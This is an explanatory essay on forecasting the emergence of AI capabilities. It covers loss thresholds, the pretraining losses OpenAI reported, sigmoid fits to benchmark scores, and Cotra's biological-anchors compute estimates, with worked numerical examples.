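Two methods try to detect an ability while ordinary test scores are still near zero or at chance. Snell and colleagues use *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and that more examples shift the onset further. They fine-tune weak models on varying numbers of examples and fit the loss at onset, E, to the number of examples, D:

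E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

The constants k, a and C are estimated from the data. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast of the loss at which a model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

They tested this on four benchmarks where the answer was already known. They used only versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or close to chance, to forecast when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to improve. The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times the compute of the small models on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two benchmarks. If training compute grows fivefold a year, these forecasts would give 5 to 11 months of warning.

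The criterion for success was fairly generous. A forecast counted if it came within 0.1 of the true loss at onset, which is roughly a threefold difference in compute by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. Many forecasts were much closer. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the onset, and they warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. They also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because their largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

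In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sample a model's answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimate the success rate as correct answers divided by attempts. In the 50-step example, a model with 80% accuracy per step would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts, so this method could just about detect its success rate. The model's error rate per step would still have to halve almost four times before it completed half of its tasks.

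They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their best result was on HumanEval, a programming test, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. In a second series of models they predicted 4.40% and the actual rate was 4.28%, and on a test of guessing films from emoji their forecast was about 19% too high. The method needs a way to check every answer automatically, and it doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses obscure small gains.

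Extrapolating from early gains can still give the wrong date. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, Hu and colleagues found that improvement sped up as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models produced too few correct answers to tell. Having many steps can't explain the acceleration, because they proved that if each step improves at its own steady rate, the hardest steps increasingly hold back the whole task and progress slows. They suggest instead that a model can have several ways to solve a problem, and one that improves faster with scale eventually overtakes the others. This fits their data better, but they describe their check of it as superficial. If this explanation is right, a forecaster who extrapolates from the earliest gains will expect the ability later than it arrives.

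## What a given level of loss says about a model's abilities

Training compute is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on the MMLU exam because Meta used more and better-filtered text, even though GPT-3 is 13 times its size and took more compute to train. The loss reflects such differences in training data. If abilities depend on the loss, a forecaster could list the loss at which each ability appeared and then track how close the trend is to the next loss on the list.

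### One curve for models of every size

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and with the same tokenizer and design. For the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they saved a version about every 43 billion tokens. They gave every version twelve tests, ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to professional exams.

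On each test, the scores of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one stopped early did equally well if their losses were equal. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then it gradually improved. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese.

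They describe an emergent ability with a simple function of the loss L:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold, f increases as the loss falls, and a score of 0 means guessing. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is again the unavoidable loss and N₀ and α are constants. The ability therefore appears at a size of

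N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

So a jump in ability at a particular model size, like those Wei and colleagues collected, can be a threshold in loss plotted against model size instead of loss.

The onset at 2.2 did not depend on right-or-wrong grading, since it still appeared on MMLU and C-Eval when the team measured the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the onset, but it got no better than 0.75, which a model can achieve without reading the question by giving all four options equal probability.

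The threshold shared by four tests is striking, but the tests are not independent. MMLU and C-Eval are similar exams, and one set of word problems is a translation of the other. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies of models with equal losses. In those studies, differences in the models' design led to different abilities after fine-tuning, and differences in their training text changed how they learned from examples in the prompt. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its loss on the correct answer, which need not change in step with its average loss over all text.

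The bigger difficulty for dating capabilities is that the team found the threshold η by training models past it. Eight of the tests had no threshold in the range the team studied, and the team warns that larger models may not have any new ones.

### The levels that OpenAI reported

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar claim about much more capable models when he published the company's losses in November 2026. The table sets the abilities he described beside each loss and the typical probability of the correct token, calculated as before:

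| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Abilities, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model starts to resolve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

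The Hindustan Times describes the test text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. "Held-out" means OpenAI keeps the code out of the training data, so a model has to predict it rather than recite it from memory. A fixed snapshot allows comparisons between models from different years. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most, but he considers it a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. These losses aren't comparable with the 2.2 found in 2024, because the text and the tokenizer were both different.

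Mathematics provides the best evidence for a threshold. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and the important results began only after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The problems had been hard enough throughout, so a change of test alone doesn't explain the jump. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that the lower loss may not have caused it either, because nearly everything about these models improves over time. The new model may also have had better training after the prediction stage.

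The loss levels in the table are also imprecise, because OpenAI measured one loss per model and the table lists the first model in which the company noticed each ability. GPT-3.5 could not reason usefully in steps and GPT-4 could, so the threshold for that ability lies somewhere between GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 and GPT-4's loss of 0.91.

### What the levels could have dated

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities would appear at these levels of loss. Yudkowsky goes only a little further in saying on X that nobody had predicted where they would appear. It is harsh to expect that prediction from outsiders, who had never seen the numbers. But OpenAI's own researchers had tracked this kind of measurement for years, and Pachocki does not claim that any of them predicted the abilities.

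Even if someone had known at the end of 2025 that models would begin to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76, they would still have needed the trend to predict when that would happen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's loss was about 0.9 at the end of 2025, so at the earlier rate it would have taken more than six years to reach 0.76, but it reached that level within a year.

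This reverses the earlier example, in which nearly all the uncertainty came from the threshold. That example allowed for a 20% error in the growth rate, but here the rate changed sevenfold. A forecaster who knew the exact threshold would have predicted a year in the early 2030s.

By the same calculation, the loss goes from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and to 0.68 in about six, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 years at the old rate. Pachocki does not know which abilities to expect at those levels and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He does mention one specific possibility, which is that AI could make a rush of discoveries in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as early as 2027. He bases this on an analogy with the sudden progress in mathematics and does not tie it to a particular loss.

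Outsiders can't easily judge how long the fast decline in loss will last. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI moved faster along the old power law by using more compute or found methods that get a lower loss from the same compute. Progress from added compute would slow down when spending does, but progress from better methods might not.

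### Abilities gained without a lower loss

Reasoning at run time can make models far more capable without lowering their loss, as the nearly flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 showed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, released more than a year later, also have similar losses.

Pachocki answers that pretraining creates abilities and later training only brings them out. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model use it. The history of reasoning models partly supports this view. OpenAI began to train models specifically to reason because GPT-4 had already turned out to be good at it. But about 18 months passed between GPT-4's release and the first reasoning model. If a loss of 0.91 was the threshold for reasoning, the date people cared about came after a model had crossed it and further work of unknown length was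 done.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much ability models gain at a constant loss. He found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the record for all open-weight reasoning models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured the loss on code, web text or other training data. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

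If it does, the loss threshold for an ability changes over time. An ability that needs a loss of 0.76 with this year's methods might need only 0.80 in a few years, as methods get more out of each base model. A forecaster would have to adjust the threshold for later training, much as effective compute adjusts for better algorithms. Nobody has yet published a loss scale adjusted this way, and Ivanov's figure is an average over many benchmarks, so it is little help with any one ability.

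Loss can also fall without a matching gain in accuracy, even within pretraining. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model accurate. For example, two models might be scored on the same ten-token answer. The first gives each correct token a probability of 60%, so its average loss is 0.51 and its first choice is right every time. The second gives nine of the correct tokens 90% and the tenth only 5%. Its average loss is lower, at 0.39, but it will almost certainly get the tenth token wrong, which makes the whole answer wrong. Over millions of tokens such cases partly cancel out, which may be why loss has tracked general ability as well as it has. They matter more for a single ability that depends on a few rare tokens.

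### Whether the losses are comparable

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. So prediction may have improved somewhat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 even though the published loss stayed flat.

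One remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this when Microsoft published the loss of its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft had tested the model on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so Suleyman says their losses are directly comparable, and he puts MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls Microsoft's access to the dataset a special case.

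Developers train on different mixtures of data, so models with the same loss on the same text, measured with the same tokenizer, may still differ in ability. A model trained on more code will probably predict code better without being better at everything else. Microsoft's figure offers a way to check how much this matters. If loss largely determines ability, MAI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol should be about equally capable after similar further training, even in fields far from programming. A large gap would suggest that a loss threshold found at one company can't be used at another.

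The comparison also places GPT-5.6 Sol slightly above 0.8. OpenAI had already applied its safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability to the earlier GPT-5.4, so the abilities Pachocki places below 0.8 are probably stronger than those that led OpenAI to apply the safeguards. "Strong cybersecurity" could therefore refer to at least two events with different thresholds.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi, who links to Ord's post on X, doubts this but grants that it is possible, particularly because OpenAI has acknowledged that the held-out sample is small. A small sample could exaggerate differences between models, but it is less likely to produce a steady fall over several of them. A more worrying possibility is that recent models have trained on code that resembles the snapshot, such as later versions of the same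 programs, and so predict it better without being more capable in general. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this, since a model from another company also scored well below GPT-4's 0.91. Measuring the same models on several unrelated texts would provide better evidence than either argument.

Finally, the unknown floor under the loss affects how much progress a given drop represents. Take two invented values:

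| Floor | Share of avoidable loss removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Share removed from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 64% |

With the lower floor, the step to 0.69 is smaller than the step from GPT-4 to OpenAI's mathematical results. With the higher floor, it is larger, even though the loss falls by less than half as much. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten near the floor while each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence. If so, a slower fall in the loss would not be a reason to expect slower progress in abilities.

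Even if the floor were known, equal drops in loss would not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. The 0.08 drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 brought useful step-by-step reasoning. Another drop of 0.08 might bring a larger or smaller gain, and we can't tell which from the size of the drop.

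## Fitting S-shaped curves to test scores

A forecaster who doesn't know what loss or index value an ability requires can sometimes estimate it by fitting a sigmoid to test scores. A straight line would eventually predict impossible scores above 100%.

### From a required score to a date

The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A model's score on a benchmark is

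score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0, so a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of C, so α is large.

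Ho and colleagues chose this shape for its simplicity. They suppose that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy, and that the change at either end is gradual. (This is compatible with exponential growth over time in the length of tasks AI can complete, because the curve relates scores to capability and not to time.)

They estimated every C, D and α together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They set the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The units are arbitrary, as on the Epoch index, which sets its scale differently.

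To find the capability at which a model reaches a required score s, a forecaster inverts the curve. The inverse of the logistic function is the logit, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), so

C = D + logit(s) / α

If the best current model has capability C₀ and the record rises by g a year, the wait in years is

T = (D + logit(s) / α − C₀) / g

This is the earlier formula for a crossing date, except that the threshold now comes from test data. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 on the Epoch index and a slope of 0.2 per point. The best model is at 149, and the record rises by 15 points a year:

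| Required score | Index level needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 149 | none |
| 50% | 160 | 9 months |
| 80% | 167 | 14 months |
| 90% | 171 | 18 months |
| 95% | 175 | 21 months |
| 99% | 183 | 27 months |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 22 points, or about 18 months. Raising the required score from 50% to 95% adds about a year. If the slope were half as steep, both periods would double. The date when AI solves a benchmark therefore depends on what score counts as solving it.

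### How an error in the score affects the date

As with the 50-step tasks, a fairly large error in a forecast score makes only a small difference to the date where the curve is steep. In the middle of the example curve, the score rises by about 6 percentage points a month. Suppose a model scores 10 points less than the forecast:

| Forecast score | Actual score | Delay in reaching the forecast score |
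|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.6 months |
| 80% | 70% | 2.2 months |
| 90% | 80% | 3.2 months |
| 95% | 85% | 4.8 months |
| 99% | 89% | 10 months |

Ho and colleagues found a typical error of about ten points in cross-validation, in which they repeatedly fitted the curve to nine tenths of the data and predicted the rest. This tests how well the curve fills gaps in existing results, which is easier than predicting the scores of future models.

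A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did equally well in the same test, but the two shapes give different dates for high scores. In the example, a line as steep as the middle of the S-shaped curve would go from 50% to 95% in 7 months, while the curve takes 12. A forecaster who needs the date of a near-perfect score therefore can't choose between the two shapes based on overall accuracy.

The date also depends on the growth rate. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the record rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. An increase of 1.65 units would take three years at the central rate, 2.5 at the fast end of the interval and 3.7 at the slow end. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42 and lengthens the wait to 3.9 years.

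As a hard test, they also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. Extending the trend from that date would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration.

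### Predicting models left out of the fit

A stricter test is to fit the curve to weaker models' scores and use it to predict the scores of stronger ones. In 2024, David Owen examined how well training compute predicts benchmark scores, and Ho and colleagues summarise his result as showing that scores are moderately predictable.

Developers want such forecasts for planning. As an example, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the goal was to forecast a large model's performance from smaller training runs so that the company could budget for it in advance. A developer can train its small and large models in the same way, which gives it an advantage over outsiders, who have to combine results from many developers' models.

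In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on ordinary benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. They condensed the scores into three numbers per model, roughly representing general ability, reasoning and programming, which captured about 97% of the variation. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to the score on a harder task.

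In their standard test, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of the other 30. They tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two kinds of arithmetic. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the smaller models were already near-perfect. They could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply, even from models that scored only slightly above chance. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well on the four tasks. On another task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the curve predicted the rise in scores but not its shape.

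Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps. For each of two agent benchmarks, they left the top tenth of models out of the fit. They report accurate predictions for GPT-4 on both benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude 2 on one.

This is good evidence that different abilities rise together, but it is less useful for predicting when they will arrive. Predicting GPT-4's agent score required GPT-4's own scores on the ordinary benchmarks, which someone forecasting before GPT-4 existed would have had to predict first. Predictions for the emergent tasks were much worse when they were based on training compute, probably because some model families get more ability than others from the same compute.

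If scores on two benchmarks are both S-shaped functions of the same capability, a forecaster can eliminate C and predict one score from the other:

logit(s₂) = (α₂ / α₁) × logit(s₁) + α₂(D₁ − D₂)

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) similarly fits a straight line to the raw scores of 34 leading models. The line predicts a model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems. The typical error is 8.2 percentage points, and the 95% prediction interval is ±16.2 points. Near the middle of the curve in the earlier example, those errors would correspond to 1.3 and 2.7 months.

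Some of the error comes from specialisation. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA than their coding scores implied, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. A curve based on one overall capability leaves out these differences, so it will date a given GPQA score too late for Google and too early for Anthropic.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall below. They divided openly available models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%. Too many newer models scored above the boundary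 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Those 2 points are an error in the share of models, so they can't be converted into months. A boundary could have the right share of models below it and still be far from the few above it. The test also isn't very demanding, since the S-shaped boundary missed the target share by 2.2 points on average and even a flat line that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6. Four of the curves stayed in place from one period to the next, but the team compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so this doesn't show that the curves can be extended to larger training runs.

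They later evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries mostly remained above the best new scores, with MATH again the main exception. That is encouraging, although a boundary set too high would also have remained above them.

### Scores near the floor

These methods work much less well when every model still scores close to zero. For harder benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues had to include larger models in the fit to get enough meaningful scores, and they left out benchmarks where no open model did well yet.

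The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose scores level off at a ceiling L, which may be below 100% because some of the answer keys are wrong or because some questions need a skill that models lack:

score = L × σ(α(C − D))

When C is far below D, σ(x) is almost exactly e^x, so the score is approximately

L × e^(−αD) × e^(αC)

Early scores can therefore reveal the slope α and the product L × e^(−αD), but not L and D separately. A high ceiling with a distant midpoint produces almost the same early scores as a low ceiling with a nearer one. Here are two such curves with a slope of 0.2:

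| Index level | Midpoint 160, ceiling 100% | Midpoint 156.5, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 145 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 150 | 12% | 11% |
| 155 | 27% | 21% |
| 160 | 50% | 33% |
| 170 | 88% | 47% |

On a test with 100 questions, luck alone typically moves a score of 12% by about 3 points. The first curve reaches 50% at an index of 160 and the second never does, but a forecaster couldn't confidently tell them apart until the index was close to 160.

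Even with a known ceiling, the slope is hard to estimate from low scores. Suppose a model at 140 scores 2%. The midpoint would be at about 159 if the slope is 0.2 and about 179 if it is 0.1, which is 16 months later. A model at 145 should then score 5% with the steeper slope and 3% with the shallower one. On a 100-question test, a difference of two correct answers would separate forecasts that are 16 months apart.

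Guessing also hides the start of the rise. With four options per question, the curve becomes 25% + 75% × σ(α(C − D)). In the example, a model 20 index points below the midpoint gains just over 1 percentage point from real ability, while luck typically moves its score by about 4 percentage points on 100 questions. The gain doesn't reach twice that noise until about 10 index points, or 8 months, before the midpoint. More questions would reduce the noise, but multiple-choice scores also depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to find scaling laws for those probabilities too.

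Forecasters deal with the ceiling in different ways. Ruan and colleagues assumed that accuracy can reach 100% and that the floor is no higher than 20%. This gives a definite midpoint, but the date will be wrong if the assumption is wrong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead estimates the ceiling from the record scores on each benchmark over time. It compares a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. Its estimate of the ceiling means little until the scores have started to level off.

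A capability index helps somewhat, because a model's C can be estimated from other benchmarks, leaving only α and D to estimate from the new one. But Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models are still on the "flat part of the sigmoid". If so, forecasts based on those estimates would give dates that are too late. They add that Owen also found it hard to forecast scores before the steep part of the curve.

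### Training that moves the curve

Fitting an S-shaped curve to test scores against pretraining compute means assuming that the same compute will keep giving the same score. This didn't hold on MATH. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest models in their data. Some of this rise may come from longer pretraining, and so more compute, because models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text.

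Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH. Someone who fitted early MATH scores against compute would have expected high scores much later than they came, even if the early scores had followed a perfect S-shaped curve.

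Better methods shift the curve by reducing the compute needed to reach a given score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. If a score requires a thousand times today's compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that score takes 4.3 years without better methods. It takes 2.0 years if the compute needed also falls sixfold a year.

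Fitting scores against a capability index avoids most of this, because the index already reflects later training and better methods. The fit can still be misleading if developers train specifically for the benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by comparing benchmarks whose results leading developers publish with benchmarks they don't report. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after a 2025 mathematics competition did unusually well on its problems, and found no clear evidence that they did.

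### How often scores follow a regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably. They counted a task as predictable only if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because they considered such curves hard to extrapolate. A sigmoid could therefore describe more than 39% of the tasks once the rise was under way, though not those on which larger models did worse or scores rose and then fell.

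The same task can also behave differently in different studies. Lourie and his co-authors compare ten tasks used by two research projects and show three on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave models a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models' losses were too close together. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which training data seemed better for a task. They conclude that researchers have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on one, though they think better techniques may make such trends more dependable.

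Regular trends seem easier to find when researchers keep more things constant. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* keeps the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, and finds that a formula with two constants closely fits the relationship between accuracy and training budget. The models had up to 17 billion parameters and were trained on up to 350 billion tokens, which takes at most about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest known training run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss corresponds to ability across different model sizes, designs and tokenizers, provided the pretraining data stay the same. Usually only a developer running its own experiments can meet such conditions.

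### How much warning a fit can give

A sigmoid fit answers the objection that nobody knows the threshold when the event is a particular score on an existing test and scores have clearly risen above the floor. The forecaster can then estimate the threshold from the test results and often date the crossing to within a few months. Deciding what score would be good enough for a job requires other evidence.

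The warning may be short, however. In the example, a forecaster who waits until the best model scores 10% has 9 months before a model reaches 50%. On a benchmark with a wider range of difficulty and half the slope, the forecaster would have 18 months. To get two years' notice in the original example, the forecaster would have to make the forecast when the best model scored about 0.2%, which would almost always look like zero on a 100-question test.

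## Probability distributions over the compute that an ability requires

A sigmoid fit needs test scores that have started to rise, and no existing test measures how close transformative AI is. A forecaster can instead estimate how much compute transformative AI requires and express the uncertainty as a threshold distribution. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She assigned probabilities to the possible answers, then estimated when a developer could afford each amount.

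### Six comparisons with biology

The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra tried to work out how much computation went into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training. She used six comparisons, which she calls anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
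| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning from examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning from examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
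| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own, and the medians come from a summary of her report by Epoch AI.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple multiplications. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by about a thousand, mainly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a tiny worm's nervous system, which performs 10⁴ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

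The other four anchors use a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much as a person does in one second. Cotra centres her distribution for F on 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train them, with K and α estimated from existing networks. A model with a higher F usually has more parameters and so needs more examples, which is why a tenfold increase in F raises the training compute about a hundredfold.

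H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The effect is clear immediately when the task is predicting the next word, but may not be clear for months when the task is mastering an unfamiliar science. Cotra considered every length from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The three horizon anchors divide a range of nine orders of magnitude.

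Developers may be able to avoid long horizons by splitting up the work. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes a model that learns only to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay. By repeating this, it might write a whole essay without training on whole essays. If research can be split up in the same way, the short-horizon anchor could be the right one.

Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the amount of compute given by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected some shortcuts to work but not all. She reserved only 10% for requirements above every anchor because training AI to do some of what animals do had already taken far less computation than evolution used. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less computation than evolution used in one second.

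### From an amount of compute to a year

Cotra then estimated when each amount of compute would become affordable. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of about a million. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years at first, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output.

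These trends gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the median in 2052. The dates are for when a developer could afford the training run, which someone would still have to carry out. The 10% reserve adds nothing to these probabilities because Cotra assumed that a requirement that high would rule out transformative AI this century.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how much the result depends on the trends. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 80 *superforecasters*, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. About 30 of the superforecasters answered questions that matched some of Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into her model:

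| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the compute required to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The probability by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to about 2090. Spending made the biggest difference. Over 25 years, Cotra's rates for spending and prices would multiply the compute a developer could buy by about a million, compared with about 540 under the superforecasters' rates. The superforecasters also predicted faster algorithmic progress, but this made up for only part of the difference in compute.

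Hadshar found that the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run was already too low by 2023. Cotra's figure of $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch's estimate of the most expensive run to date.

Nobody in the tournament forecast the compute requirement itself, so the 20% combines the superforecasters' trends with Cotra's threshold distribution. They probably would not have accepted that distribution. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median forecast was 3.75%. (They were asked about growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, which isn't quite what Cotra was forecasting.)

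Progress since then has been faster than either group assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a comparison in which Cotra's assumptions amount to 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, while the observed rate was 10.7-fold. Covering twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance in her model, takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 years at the second.

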